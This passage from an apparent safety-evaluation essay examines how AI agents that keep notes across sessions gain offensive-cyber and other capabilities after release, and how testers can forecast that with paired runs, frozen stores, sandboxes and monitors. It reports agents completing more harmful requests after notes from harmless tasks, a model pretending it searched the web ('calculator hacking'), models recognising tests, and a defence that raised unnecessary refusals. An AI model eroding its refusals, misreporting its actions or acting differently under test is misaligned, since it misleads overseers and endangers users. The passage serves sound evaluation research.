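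An attacker can start over as often as they like against a target that resets, such as a copy of a program on their own computer. They may have only one chance against a target that keeps state, such as a login page that locks an account after several failures. Wei and colleagues call these non-stateful and stateful environments. These terms describe the target, whereas "stateful run" describes the agent.

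The 40% figure applies to targets that reset, and its baseline is a single attempt. In the most successful method, the agent tried each exercise repeatedly, and after each failure the model wrote itself a short note with one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. These notes work like a small experience library for a single task. An appendix gives the average number of exercises, out of 36, that remained unsolved, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the notes from that of simply trying again.

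| Attempts per exercise | Unsolved with fresh attempts | Unsolved with notes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.08 | 16.20 |
| 2 | 11.51 | 11.20 |
| 5 | 8.86 | 8.00 |
| 10 | 6.99 | 6.70 |

Ten fresh attempts improved on the baseline by 39% and ten attempts with notes by 40%, so repetition accounts for nearly all of the gain. The two series also differed by more than one exercise at the first attempt, when neither agent had notes, so the later differences may be due to chance.

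When a target keeps state, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand on other exercises. Wei and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. In the first, they trained the model on 33 of its own successful runs. They report that this raised scores on the test exercises, but their count of failures in single attempts rose slightly, from 16.2 to 16.8. In the second, they kept the weights fixed and had the model repeatedly redesign the agent's workflow, the program that organises its planning and use of tools, based on how earlier designs scored on 54 practice exercises. Two rounds reduced the number of unsolved test exercises from 16.2 to 13.2, a gain of about 8 percentage points and a normalised gain of 19%. Seven more rounds brought no further improvement.

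The workflow result is closest to the opening case because practice on some exercises helped with others while the weights stayed fixed. A gain of 8 points would use up most of the company's 10-point margin. But the agent had changed its own software rather than its notes, and all the exercises came from one competition. The model was also weak even for its time. In single attempts, it failed about 97% of the exercises from a harder, university-level competition.

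### Learning from failed attacks

*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that learning can do more than repetition. After each failure, the system diagnoses what went wrong and revises the agent's strategy, its rules for issuing commands, the software that filters what it observes, and its library of skills. It develops several versions of the agent in parallel and keeps the most promising. The revised agents try the same target again, for at most 16 attempts in total.

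Giving an unchanged agent 16 fresh attempts instead of four raised its solve rate by an average of only 1.4 points across four models and four sets of tasks. CyberEvolver's solve rate was 13.6 points higher than the unchanged agent's after 16 attempts, and it used 17.5% fewer tokens. Its advantage ranged from 5 to 39 points. By the third round of revision, it had solved a challenge that only 4.1% of 1,096 competing teams solved.

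However, the agent learned about one target at a time, and Fan and colleagues did not study whether its improvements carry over to other targets. They did test ACE, the playbook system described earlier, with one playbook shared across targets, which is much closer to a lasting experience library. Their main table compares four attempts with ACE against 16 without it, but it also gives the figures for a fairer comparison, with four attempts each. In that comparison, the shared playbook lowered the success rate by about 2 points on average. It raised the rate by more than one point in only three of the 16 combinations of model and task set.

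*When Skills Don't Help* (2026) also reports a negative result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 15 security exercises with different kinds of written guidance, including lessons distilled from earlier sessions. Each of the four conditions had only 45 runs, so the experiment could have missed a gain as large as the company's margin. Part of the problem may be that agents do not act on what they have learned. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026) found that agents for penetration testing (authorized attacks to find a system's weaknesses) repeated mistakes within and across runs.

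*When LLMs Team Up* (2026) reports a much steeper improvement. Its agents shared a memory that accepted only validated entries. The exercises required working out what a compiled program does, and the agents' completion rate rose from near zero in the first run to about 80% in the fifth. But the agents were repeating the same exercises, so the memory could have held much of each solution.

A user who keeps attacking the same system may therefore get much more from an agent than its first attempts suggest. There is much weaker evidence that notes make an agent a better attacker in general.

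### Measurements by institutes and evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, published several measurements of much stronger models' cyber capabilities in 2026, but these vary the computing budget rather than the agent's experience. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag exercises, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Every model's success rate was still rising at that limit. In simulated attacks on a corporate network and an industrial control system, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

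Tests with restricted token budgets can greatly underestimate what an agent can do. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the strongest models with a budget of 2.5 million tokens have an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they have the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. AISI had kept the lower limit on purpose, because without it the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate their time horizons.

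These differences are elicitation gaps rather than effects of experience, because each attempt was independent and the agent had no notes from other tasks. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI for security risks, runs a set of tests on real systems called *FrontierCyber*, which also starts every run from the same configuration. Fixed starting conditions let evaluators compare models fairly, but they would normally exclude anything an agent learned in earlier runs.

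Experience might produce some of the same gains as a larger token budget. An agent whose notes let it skip much of the exploration could finish a task in 2.5 million tokens that would otherwise take many more. If so, testers who already allow very large budgets would miss less of the gain from experience. AISI's measurements do not show whether this happens.

### The argument from automatic checking

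Automatic checking should help agents learn from their own work in cybersecurity. In a capture-the-flag exercise, software can immediately check whether an agent has found the hidden string, so the agent can practise without supervision and store only methods that worked. Fan and colleagues contrast this with ordinary programming, where a change can pass every test and still be poor code. Wei and colleagues add that successful attacks can be very profitable, so attackers have a reason to pay for a lot of practice.

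*SelfOp* (2026) describes a system based on this kind of feedback. An agent running on GPT-5.4-mini attempts a batch of security tasks, and software marks each attempt pass or fail. A separate optimiser edits the agent's skill file before the next batch. The model's weights never change, and no expert has to judge the work.

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much a verdict helps on five benchmarks, none of them in cybersecurity. Models could submit as many answers as they liked, and they learned each answer's score in only one of the two conditions. The researchers scored each run by its best answer.

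On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, resubmission added 25.2 points with verdicts and 9.3 without. On a software engineering benchmark, it added 16.0 points with verdicts and 12.7 without. The verdicts made no significant difference to success on advanced mathematics, command-line tasks or medical questions. On command-line tasks, this may be because agents can already run their work and see whether it fails. On medical questions, models had no such check and still gained little from being given a score, so feedback is evidently not enough if the model cannot work out how to improve.

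On the medical questions, models without feedback from a checker sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one. An agent that does this could easily save the wrong lesson. The study's cyber tasks always came with verdicts, so its results do not show how much the gains on those tasks depended on that feedback.

Automatic checking is also less useful in real attacks than in exercises. An agent can learn from a verdict that it failed but not why, and Fan and colleagues point out that defended systems deliberately hide information about why attempts fail. The agent may not get a second attempt if the first changes the target's state. Targets also differ so much in the tools and reasoning they require that Fan and colleagues adapted their agent to each one separately. This variation weakens the earlier suggestion that the agent in the opening case would do well on the original hacking test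 because its daily work resembles the test.

### Biology and the laboratory

In biology, a plan can look convincing and still fail in the laboratory. An agent that only gives written advice may never learn whether the advice worked, so its store could fill with untested suggestions. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) contrasts biology with mathematics and physics, where researchers can often evaluate ideas without a physical experiment. If the argument from checking is right, tests of biological capabilities should go out of date more slowly than tests of hacking as agents gain experience.

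Automated laboratories are an exception. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to one to improve a method for making proteins without living cells. The model designed experiments and used the results to plan the next round. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that this reduced the cost per gram by 40% and raised the protein concentration by 27%. According to R&D World, the work took 36,000 experiments over six months. The feedback was reliable, but getting it required a robotic laboratory and months of experiments.

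*A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes ProtoPilot, which updates a library of skills as it works. When two stages of a routine DNA-assembly experiment failed, the system revised the procedure, and later experiments produced the intended sequences. The library mainly helps ProtoPilot turn written procedures into instructions for laboratory robots. Software can check much of that work without an experiment, such as whether the robot can handle the specified volumes. Some laboratory skills can therefore be checked automatically even when the biological outcome can't. But the paper reports results only for the whole system, so we can't tell how much the library contributed.

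Other systems are at an earlier stage. *BioAgent* (2026) presents an agent that acquires and reuses laboratory skills, but leaves broader tests of reuse across procedures to future work. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) demonstrates unsupervised learning with dye and water, to avoid the complexity of biology. For now, the exception applies mainly to customers with access to an automated laboratory. A customer who connects an agent to one gives it both new ways to act and reliable feedback.

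### How experience changes refusals

A store can also make an agent more willing to help a malicious user. Zhao and colleagues, whose household simulation appeared earlier, tested this with web-browsing agents that collected notes only from harmless tasks and then received harmful requests. As a control, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the share of harmful requests the agents carried out.

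| Model | No notes | Notes from harmless tasks | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |

The longer input alone made almost no difference, so the content of the notes must have caused most of the change. Zhao and colleagues explain that the notes describe how to complete tasks but not when to decline them. In most of the cases they examined, the notes either contained an action that was harmless in its original setting but dangerous in the new one, or gave the agent a general routine for completing tasks. Retrieving more notes at a time led to more unsafe behaviour, even though each note was harmless.

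In the remaining cases, the notes corrected a formatting error that had stopped the agent from completing the task. This was the main cause in 39% of the cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the household simulation. The agent had become more able to carry out the request, not more willing, so the share of harmful requests completed measures both ability and willingness.

Small increases in willingness and skill can multiply. Suppose the agent in the opening case attempts 20% of harmful requests before release and succeeds in 40% of its attempts, so a malicious user gets what they want 8% of the time. If the agent later attempts 30% and succeeds in 55% of those, the figure roughly doubles to 16.5%. A test before release that relies on refusals would have measured 8%, and a test of a version without refusals would have measured 40%, still below the later 55%.

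Experience can also make an agent more cautious, depending on what the agent records. When Zhao and colleagues added notes about refusing harmful requests, unsafe behaviour rose much less, even if the store also contained notes about carrying out such requests. But the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes a system designed to turn the attacks it encounters into security policies. On one benchmark, these policies lowered success on harmless tasks from 66.9% to 64.7% and raised the rate of unnecessary refusals from zero to 5.1%. An agent in ordinary use may meet few requests it should refuse, so without such a system, most of its notes will be about completing tasks.

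## How to test an agent with the experience it will later have

A test before release can measure what an agent will gain from six months of work only if testers first give the agent comparable experience. Researchers have developed several ways to do this, nearly all for harmless tasks such as research, programming and board games. These methods differ mainly in where the experience comes from and how often testers measure its effect.

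### Paired runs

The simplest design compares the stateful and stateless runs that define the gain. Only the experience store differs between them, so the comparison separates the effect of experience from the effects of better elicitation and new permissions. Each repetition takes about twice the resources of an ordinary test.

The result depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Asawa and colleagues require tasks to have the shared hidden structure described earlier. They also require that agents start well below the best possible score and that early problems give feedback that helps with later ones. They argue that stringing together problems from existing benchmarks can't meet these conditions, because benchmark designers choose varied and independent problems. A typical hacking test would have the same drawback. If the imaginary company ran its hacking tasks in sequence with memory switched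 on, it might find almost no gain and miss what the agent would learn from months of work on related software.

A gain can also have causes other than experience, so testers need controls. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents built forecasting models for energy data. The agents received notes from earlier tasks in the series, notes from an unrelated series, or no notes. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, relevant and unrelated notes improved the final result by similar amounts, so some of the benefit may have come from having any notes at all.

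In another useful control from Lei and colleagues' benchmark of skills, a model writes a skill from a description of the task family before any attempt at a task, and never revises it. If that skill helps as much as one written after practice, the model already had the knowledge, and better elicitation could have brought it out.

### Gains under a fixed budget

Experience may help an agent succeed at more tasks, or only help it succeed at the same tasks sooner. To tell the two apart, testers give the agent a fixed budget of time or computing power and record how its best result improves as it uses that budget.

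Qin and colleagues did this with machine-learning research. Five agents worked through series of three to five related problems, with 30 minutes for each. In the stateful runs, the agent kept its conversation, files and code from one problem to the next. The researchers gave the datasets neutral names so that agents could not recognise them and apply a known solution. They scored every submission afterwards on hidden data and calculated:

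U = (1 ÷ B) × ∫₀ᴮ best(t) dt

Here B is the budget and best(t) is the best score the agent has reached by time t, so U is the average of that best score over the whole budget. An agent that reaches 0.80 after 5 of its 30 minutes and never improves has a U of 0.67. One that takes 20 minutes to reach the same final score has a U of 0.27. The table gives the stateful score minus the stateless score, in points out of 100.

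| Agent | Gain in U | Gain in first solution | Gain in final solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 21.3 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.9 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.5 | 1.3 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.1 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 |

Experience mostly saved time. After a quarter of the allotted time, the stateful agents led by an average of 24.0 points, but at the deadline they led by only 1.2. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol 15, 30 and 60 minutes on one series, experience improved its final solution less as the time limit increased.

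These results suggest that testers who allow very large budgets, as AISI does for cyber tasks, already measure some of the improvement that experience would bring. A large budget helps less in predicting an attack that allows only one attempt, because the first solution matters most there. Four of the five agents produced a better first solution with experience. In the test with different budgets, experience improved the first solution more when the agent had more time, perhaps because working longer on earlier problems gave it more to carry over.

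The series were very short, however, and the researchers ran most comparisons only once. When they repeated the comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol, its gain in U varied by up to 7.1 points, more than its average gain.

### Practice followed by tests with a frozen store

A paired run over a short series cannot show how well an agent will perform in month six. To measure that, testers let the agent practise on one set of tasks, freeze its store at regular intervals, and test the agent each time on tasks it has never seen. The agent must never receive the results of these tests, or it could learn from them.

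*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) used this design with board games and the dungeon game NetHack. In each of the main chess experiment's 20 rounds, an agent played 16 practice games against a chess program, reviewed them, and revised its notes and tools. At each checkpoint, it also played 12 new games at the same difficulty and 12 against stronger opponents. The model's weights never changed, and every game began with a fresh conversation.

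Claude Fable 5 scored 37.5% at the start and averaged 73.3% over the last five checkpoints. Claude Opus 5 rose from 25.0% to 66.4%. Both achieved more than half of the available improvement, about the same share as Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's database experiment. Much of what Fable 5 carried forward was code. In one run, it wrote a chess engine and improved it after particular mistakes. For example, after a game in which it had left its king exposed, it added a search for ways out of check.

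This design measures the final gain rather than an average over the whole series. It also tests how far learning carries over to stronger opponents. In Go, Fable 5 rose from 20% to 80% at the practice difficulty and from 0% to 50% against stronger opponents. But the games do not show whether learning would transfer to different work. GPT-5.6 Sol improved a great deal at chess and Hex, while its average NetHack score fell from about 570 to 420.

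An agent's progress can be uneven. Opus 5 improved substantially at Go until the last checkpoint, when a mistake in building a tool caused its performance to drop sharply. A tester who measured only at the end would have concluded the agent had learned little. For a safety decision, the best checkpoint matters more than the last, because a customer may be able to restore an earlier version of the store.

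Choosing the best of many scores introduces a different error, because the highest score is probably partly luck. With 12 games at each checkpoint, one extra win raises the score by more than 8 percentage points. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) uses one hidden set of tasks for tests before the first update and after every later decision about memory, and a separate set to test the final store. Testers could similarly reserve a fresh set of hacking tasks to check the highest score.

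More frequent tests make it less likely that testers will miss a peak or a drop in performance. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) studied neural networks whose weights changed as they learned. Testing after every update revealed severe drops when the networks switched to a new task. To save computation, the paper suggests testing less often or using fewer examples each time. Testers of an agent could combine the two, with a small test every few sessions and the full test at longer intervals.

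Practice can be cheap. Singh and colleagues estimate that, on the small board games, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 points per $1,000 of learning cost before its improvement levelled off, while Fable 5 gained 57. At those rates, a gain of 10 points costs about $34 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $175 for Fable 5, not counting the tests. Practising on realistic computer networks would cost much more.

A flat curve can mean that the agent isn't using its store. GPT-5.6 Luna played about 98% of the relevant chess moves without using any of its saved tools or notes. In the harder chess test, GPT-5.5 used its saved material on nearly every relevant move at checkpoints 2 to 8. After that it used the material on no more than half of them, although the material had not changed. Testers should therefore check the logs and, if necessary, repeat the test with a clear instruction to consult the store.

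As in other experiments, extra computing time may explain part of the gain. Singh and colleagues did not separate its effect from that of feedback. They suggest comparing the agent with one that uses the same amount of computing to reflect without feedback.

### Why testers have to observe a plateau

Testers will usually have to stop practice before month six and estimate the rest of the curve. In a hypothetical example, an agent takes a hacking test after 0, 10, 20 and 40 practice sessions, and the danger level is 0.50.

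| Practice sessions | Score | Straight line through sessions 10 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 40 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The agent is approaching a ceiling of 0.60, and the remaining distance shrinks by 40% every ten sessions. After n sessions, its score is:

S(n) = 0.60 − 0.30 × 0.6^(n/10)

It reaches the danger level when 0.6^(n/10) = 1/3, which gives n ≈ 21.5. The agent therefore crosses the line near session 22.

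Suppose the testers stop at session 20. If they extend a straight line through their last two scores, they predict 0.63 at session 40, which is 7 points too high and higher than the agent will ever score. They might instead notice that the gain has slowed from 12 points to 7 and assume learning is almost over. They would then record a final score of about 0.49, just below the danger level, and release an agent that crosses it two sessions later.

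Fitting a curve seems to solve the problem. If each gain is a constant fraction of the one before, testers can estimate the ceiling from the starting score S₀ and two successive gains, d₁ and d₂:

ceiling = S₀ + d₁² ÷ (d₁ − d₂)

With gains of 0.12 and 0.07, the estimate is 0.30 + 0.0144 ÷ 0.05 ≈ 0.59, which is nearly right. But small errors in the scores change it a lot. A score 2 points lower at session 20 (0.47) would put the estimated ceiling at 0.51, and a score 2 points higher (0.51) would put it at 0.78. On a test of 100 independent tasks, the standard error near these scores is about 5 points, so an error of 2 points is common.

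The formula also assumes that the curve keeps its shape, but an agent may improve slowly for weeks and then write a tool that lets it do many more tasks. Testers have good evidence of a plateau only when the score stays level over several checkpoints while the agent keeps encountering new work. Even then, the evidence covers only that kind of work.

Singh and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to each agent's scores and call the agent saturated at the first checkpoint where the curve has completed 90% of its rise. If no checkpoint has reached that point, they extend the curve to at most three times the learning cost already observed. GPT-5.5 was still improving slowly at the end of its board games, and they report that they could not establish its plateau. Evaluators writing a safety report should likewise list the plateau as unknown when they cannot establish it.

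### Task streams with controlled relations

What an agent learns depends on how its practice relates to the test, so some researchers control that relation. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) build streams of tasks in which solutions, evidence or procedures from early tasks are deliberately useful later, and compare them with ordinary streams that don't guarantee this overlap. The controlled streams showed much more clearly which memory systems learn well and which learn badly. On ordinary streams and unseen tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes lowered performance.

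A stream built around security work helps to estimate how far the agent could improve if its job resembled the dangerous task, while a stream of ordinary office work helps to estimate what most customers' agents would learn. A test that used only the office stream would not cover the customer in the opening case, but relying on the security stream alone would exaggerate the danger from an assistant that books meetings.

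Testers can also vary how they mix tasks. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) drew 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks and presented them in three ways. The agent kept a separate store for each benchmark, worked through the benchmarks one after another with a single store, or met all the tasks in a random mixture. It did not receive the correct answers and had to learn from its own results and reflection.

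GPT-5.4 averaged 45.8% without learning. With ACE's playbook, it scored 47.1% when each benchmark had its own store and 42.4% in the mixture. Another memory system, A-Mem, scored 47.7% with separate stores and 50.4% in the mixture. So a tester who tried only one system in one arrangement could find either a gain or a loss.

Task order also seemed to matter a great deal. With A-Mem and separate stores, GPT-5.4's score on a customer-service benchmark was 50.0%, plus or minus 36.2 points, over three random orders. Some of that spread may be ordinary variation between runs, but either way testers can learn little from one run in one order.

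*ContinualSkillBench* arranges 100 linked subtasks in each of five fields by increasing difficulty and opportunity to reuse skills. Agents generally performed better when they worked through the subtasks in sequence, but the improvement varied widely across models and fields. Designing such sequences takes expert labour. For the benchmark by Asawa and colleagues, each round of checking a task took two or three experts an average of 2.14 hours each.

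### Stores from experts and earlier models

Testers can avoid months of practice by giving the agent a full store on the first day. They can ask security experts to write one, which helps to estimate what a knowledgeable attacker could add. They can also copy one from an earlier model that has already done the work, which helps to estimate what customers get when they upgrade the model and keep their notes. Both tests are quick to run once the store exists.

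Testing an agent with notes from experts or from a predecessor doesn't show the most it could do with experience. Experts may leave out a trick that an agent would find by trial and error, and notes written by one model can lower another's performance, as some of the earlier experiments on transfer found. A predecessor's store may also contain a customer's passwords and private data, so developers would need permission to use it and a safe place to run the test.

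In *DelegateEval*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure how much an agent benefits from the expertise it is given, separately from how much it benefits from later learning. The method is for agents that serve outside clients on behalf of a professional, and they have not yet tried it. They would first test a fixed version of the agent that uses the professional's knowledge, then measure how much updates from later work add.

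The same division would help in the opening case. Suppose the agent scores 40% with an empty store, 48% with an expert's store, and 55% after it has used and extended that store for six months. The expert's notes add 8 points, a gain that testers could have found before release by writing similar notes. The other 7 points come from the agent's later work.

### Trajectory sandboxes with simulated users

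When an agent is tested on a fixed log of conversations, its answers can't change what users ask next. *AMemGym* (2026) argues that this misleads developers. It instead uses simulated users that respond to the agent and reveal information about themselves over a long conversation.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a larger version, which they call a trajectory elicitation sandbox. Many copies of an agent run in parallel through long series of sessions, and their experience comes from three sources:

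- Evaluators set some of the tasks, including hostile ones, so that they can test particular conditions.
- Simulated users and environments react to what the agent does.
- The agent chooses some of its own work, if it would have that freedom after release.

Feedback can come from fixed rules, simulated people or the agent's own reflection. At regular intervals, the sandbox pauses learning and runs the usual tests of what the agent can do and tends to do.

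This design can detect gains that depend on an agent's exchanges with its users, as well as gradual changes in its refusals. If simulated attackers choose the tasks, testers can also estimate how much effort it takes to steer the agent into a dangerous state. This is probably the most expensive design, because testers must pay for the simulated people and their working environment as well as the agent and the repeated tests.

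Poor simulation is the main risk. *Momento* (2026), a benchmark that relies on simulated users, acknowledges that they do not always behave realistically. Over long periods, their goals and activities also have to stay consistent with what has happened around them. If a simulated user forgets that the agent repaired a server last week, the agent may learn that its repairs don't last. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by modelling people and their shared environment together. Pacchiardi and colleagues also warn that an agent that recognises the sandbox as a test might choose its work differently there.

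### How many months fit into weeks of testing

An agent that runs eight hours a day, five days a week, works 1,040 hours in six months. Testers could reproduce those hours in just over six weeks by running the agent day and night, without speeding up any session. They can save more time if the agent normally spends much of its day waiting for people.

*From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) gives a rough measure of heavier use. Its simulated people hold an average of 155 sessions with an assistant in a week, 615 in a month and 1,991 in a quarter. At the quarterly rate, they would hold about 4,000 sessions in six months. If each session took ten minutes, one copy of the agent would have to run continuously for four weeks to complete them. If each took an hour, the test would take almost six months, about as long as the use it simulates. With more computers, testers could run more copies at once,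 but each copy would take just as long, because each session depends on the notes from earlier ones.

Existing tests are much shorter. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) follows agents through 50 to 200 sessions, which the simulated people in *From Recall to Forgetting* would get through in two to nine days. *MetaClaw* (2026) covers 44 simulated working days with 934 questions. In the first 30 days, the agent learns how its previous answer scored before it attempts the next question, so it gets more reliable feedback than most real jobs provide.

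Testers may not need every session, because much of an agent's work is repetitive and the fiftieth similar request teaches it little. In NetHack, the curve fitted to Claude Opus 5.5's scores reached saturation at checkpoint 11, after about 110 practice games. Testers could keep the sessions that introduce new problems and drop many of the rest. But repetition also shows an agent which rules are reliable and fills its store with clutter. A shortened history could miss both effects, so testers should compare its results with those from at least one complete history.

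For software work with automatic checks, four to six weeks could plausibly provide the useful part of six months' experience. Other experience is hard to speed up. A laboratory agent has to wait for cells to grow, and testers can't supply next spring's software updates or a customer complaint that arrives three months after the mistake.

### Monitors that forecast change

Even a good sandbox covers only imagined customers. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose using its records to train a predictive monitor, a model that predicts what an agent will be able and inclined to do, given its current state and upcoming work. The training data would consist of the agent's state at one time, the sessions that followed, and the test results afterwards. The monitor could then warn that a customer's agent will probably pass the danger level within the next 50 sessions.

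A useful monitor has to report its uncertainty and raise an alarm when an agent becomes hard to predict. Once trained, it could take much less work than repeating the full hacking test for every customer. But it needs many complete histories for training and access to each customer's store. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an early example, a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates within a single input. They cite no such monitor for agents with lasting stores.

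They also identify two obstacles that more data might not remove. Both come from the study of dynamical systems, whose next state depends on their present state.

**Sensitivity to small differences.** A forecast relies on similar agents with similar work remaining similar. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially:

d(t) ≈ d₀ × e^(λt)

Here d₀ is the initial difference, d(t) is the difference after time t, and λ is the growth rate, called the Lyapunov exponent. If the differences between two agents doubled every ten sessions, they would be about 1,000 times as large after 100 sessions. Measuring the starting state twice as precisely would extend a reliable forecast by only ten sessions. Weather forecasters face this problem even though they understand the underlying equations well.

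For example, two copies of an agent that keeps notes might try the same script, and a brief network fault might make it fail for one of them. That copy would note that the method does not work and spend the next month on other methods, while the other copy would build a collection of tools around the script.

A system may settle into one of several stable patterns, called attractors, depending on where it starts and what happens to it. A run that settles into one reveals nothing about the others. The notes in an agent's store affect what it retrieves, which affects what it writes next, so early habits can reinforce themselves. Even if every copy in the sandbox settles into harmless work, a rare sequence of tasks might lead another copy into dangerous behavior.

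Even if 100 independent copies all turn out harmless, the true share of dangerous ones could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level, or 300 agents among 10,000 customers. The calculation also assumes that the simulated work resembles the customers' work and that no attacker is searching for the rare sequence.

Both obstacles are easier to demonstrate than to rule out. Two copies that diverge are enough to show sensitivity, and one unexpected outcome can reveal another end state, but no finite number of runs can prove that neither exists. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider both plausible for today's systems, but say that only experiments can show how common or severe they are. The large spread between task orders in AgentStream is consistent with sensitivity but is far from enough to show chaos.

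A developer may not need to predict how each copy of an agent will develop. If individual histories are unpredictable but the share of agents that pass the danger level is stable, the developer can still estimate that share in a sandbox, much as an insurer can estimate the number of accidents without knowing who will have one.

### Systems that are easier to test

Pacchiardi and colleagues also ask developers to choose ways of learning that avoid these obstacles, and suggest four directions:

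- **Contractive updates** make differences between copies shrink over time, so that a small accident early on has little effect later.
- **Chosen learning goals** affect both obstacles. Curiosity leads an agent to explore states that a test would otherwise miss, but makes it more sensitive to small differences. A preference for the familiar makes it steadier, but may trap it in one pattern.
- **Gated adaptation** stops an agent from accumulating experience beyond the period for which forecasts are reliable.
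- **Circuit-breakers** pause learning or restore an earlier state when a monitor can no longer predict the agent or finds it heading into unfamiliar territory.

Gating and circuit-breakers suit an experience library because software can make a store read-only or restore a saved copy. A developer who had tested 40 sessions of learning could freeze each store after 40 sessions and reopen it only after another test. The customer would lose some of the improvement the store provides. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect market pressure to lead only some developers to accept such limits voluntarily.

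### Inspection of the store

Reading an agent's memory store takes much less work than running a full test. *MemAudit* (2026) does this systematically for personal assistants. A simulated user with a hidden set of facts works with an agent over several tasks, and auditors then examine what the agent's memory has retained. The systems compared differ only in their memory module, and the auditors separate memory failures from cases where the user never revealed the fact.

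Inspection can help testers choose which stores to run through the hacking test, but it cannot replace that test, and the chess experiments show another reason why. Four models used their saved material on 94% to 98% of relevant moves but scored very differently. Testers therefore can't judge how well an agent performs from how relevant its store looks or how often the agent consults it.

### OpenAI's simulation of deployment

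A developer with an earlier product has records of real use, so it doesn't need to invent users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI uses such records to forecast misbehaviour. OpenAI takes conversations with a previous model, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and has the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders then count how often the replies contain any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model, so OpenAI can compare its forecasts with what happened.

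The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts where they could, for types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 92% of these cases, and the usual prompts did so in 54%. Most of the simulation's estimates of frequency were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that nothing would change.

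Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. If the environments had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

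The method's simulated conversations look much more realistic than ordinary tests. When the researchers asked a model to identify tests, it flagged 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones, compared with at least 98.9% of runs from traditional evaluations. A model that behaves differently when it notices a test is therefore less likely to distort the result.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and servers. The researchers had another model imitate tool responses in roughly 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When they gave that model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, a second model could no longer tell simulated work from real work. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these aids.

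The main limitation for agents with growing stores is that the new model writes only one reply in a history produced by an older model, so it never works from its own notes. If it would have recorded a useful exploit in the first week and built on it for months, the simulation would miss this. The researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but a few turns of conversation are a poor guide to months of accumulated notes. They also caution that their results are not evidence of robustness to sudden changes in what models can access or do. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million.

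The method also measures how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, whereas a capability test measures what it can do when someone tries hard. A developer could still adapt the method to stores. With permission, they could take sessions from customers whose agents have worked for six months and run the new model on them with and without those customers' notes. Comparing the runs would show how an inherited store changes the new model's behaviour, but not what the model would later add to it.

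### A minimum protocol

No single design covers both the agent's likely work and the most dangerous use of its experience. A developer could combine the cheaper ones as follows:

1. Fix the model, software, tools, permissions and budget. Elicit the best score you can on the dangerous tasks with an empty store.
2. Prepare two streams of practice, one that resembles customers' expected work and one close to the dangerous capability. Keep all test tasks out of both.
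3. Run each stream in at least three different orders, with the kind of feedback the agent will get after release.
4. At regular intervals, copy and freeze each store and run the dangerous tasks with it. Delete anything the agent writes during the test.
5. Check whether the agent reads its store. If it does not, repeat the test with instructions to do so.
6. Run the test with an expert's store, with a predecessor's store if customers will be able to keep one, and with unrelated notes as a control.
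7. Continue until the scores stay level over several checkpoints. If time runs out first, report that the plateau is unknown and base the decision on a cautious forecast.
8. Test the highest-scoring store again on fresh tasks, and compare the upper end of the uncertainty range with the danger level.

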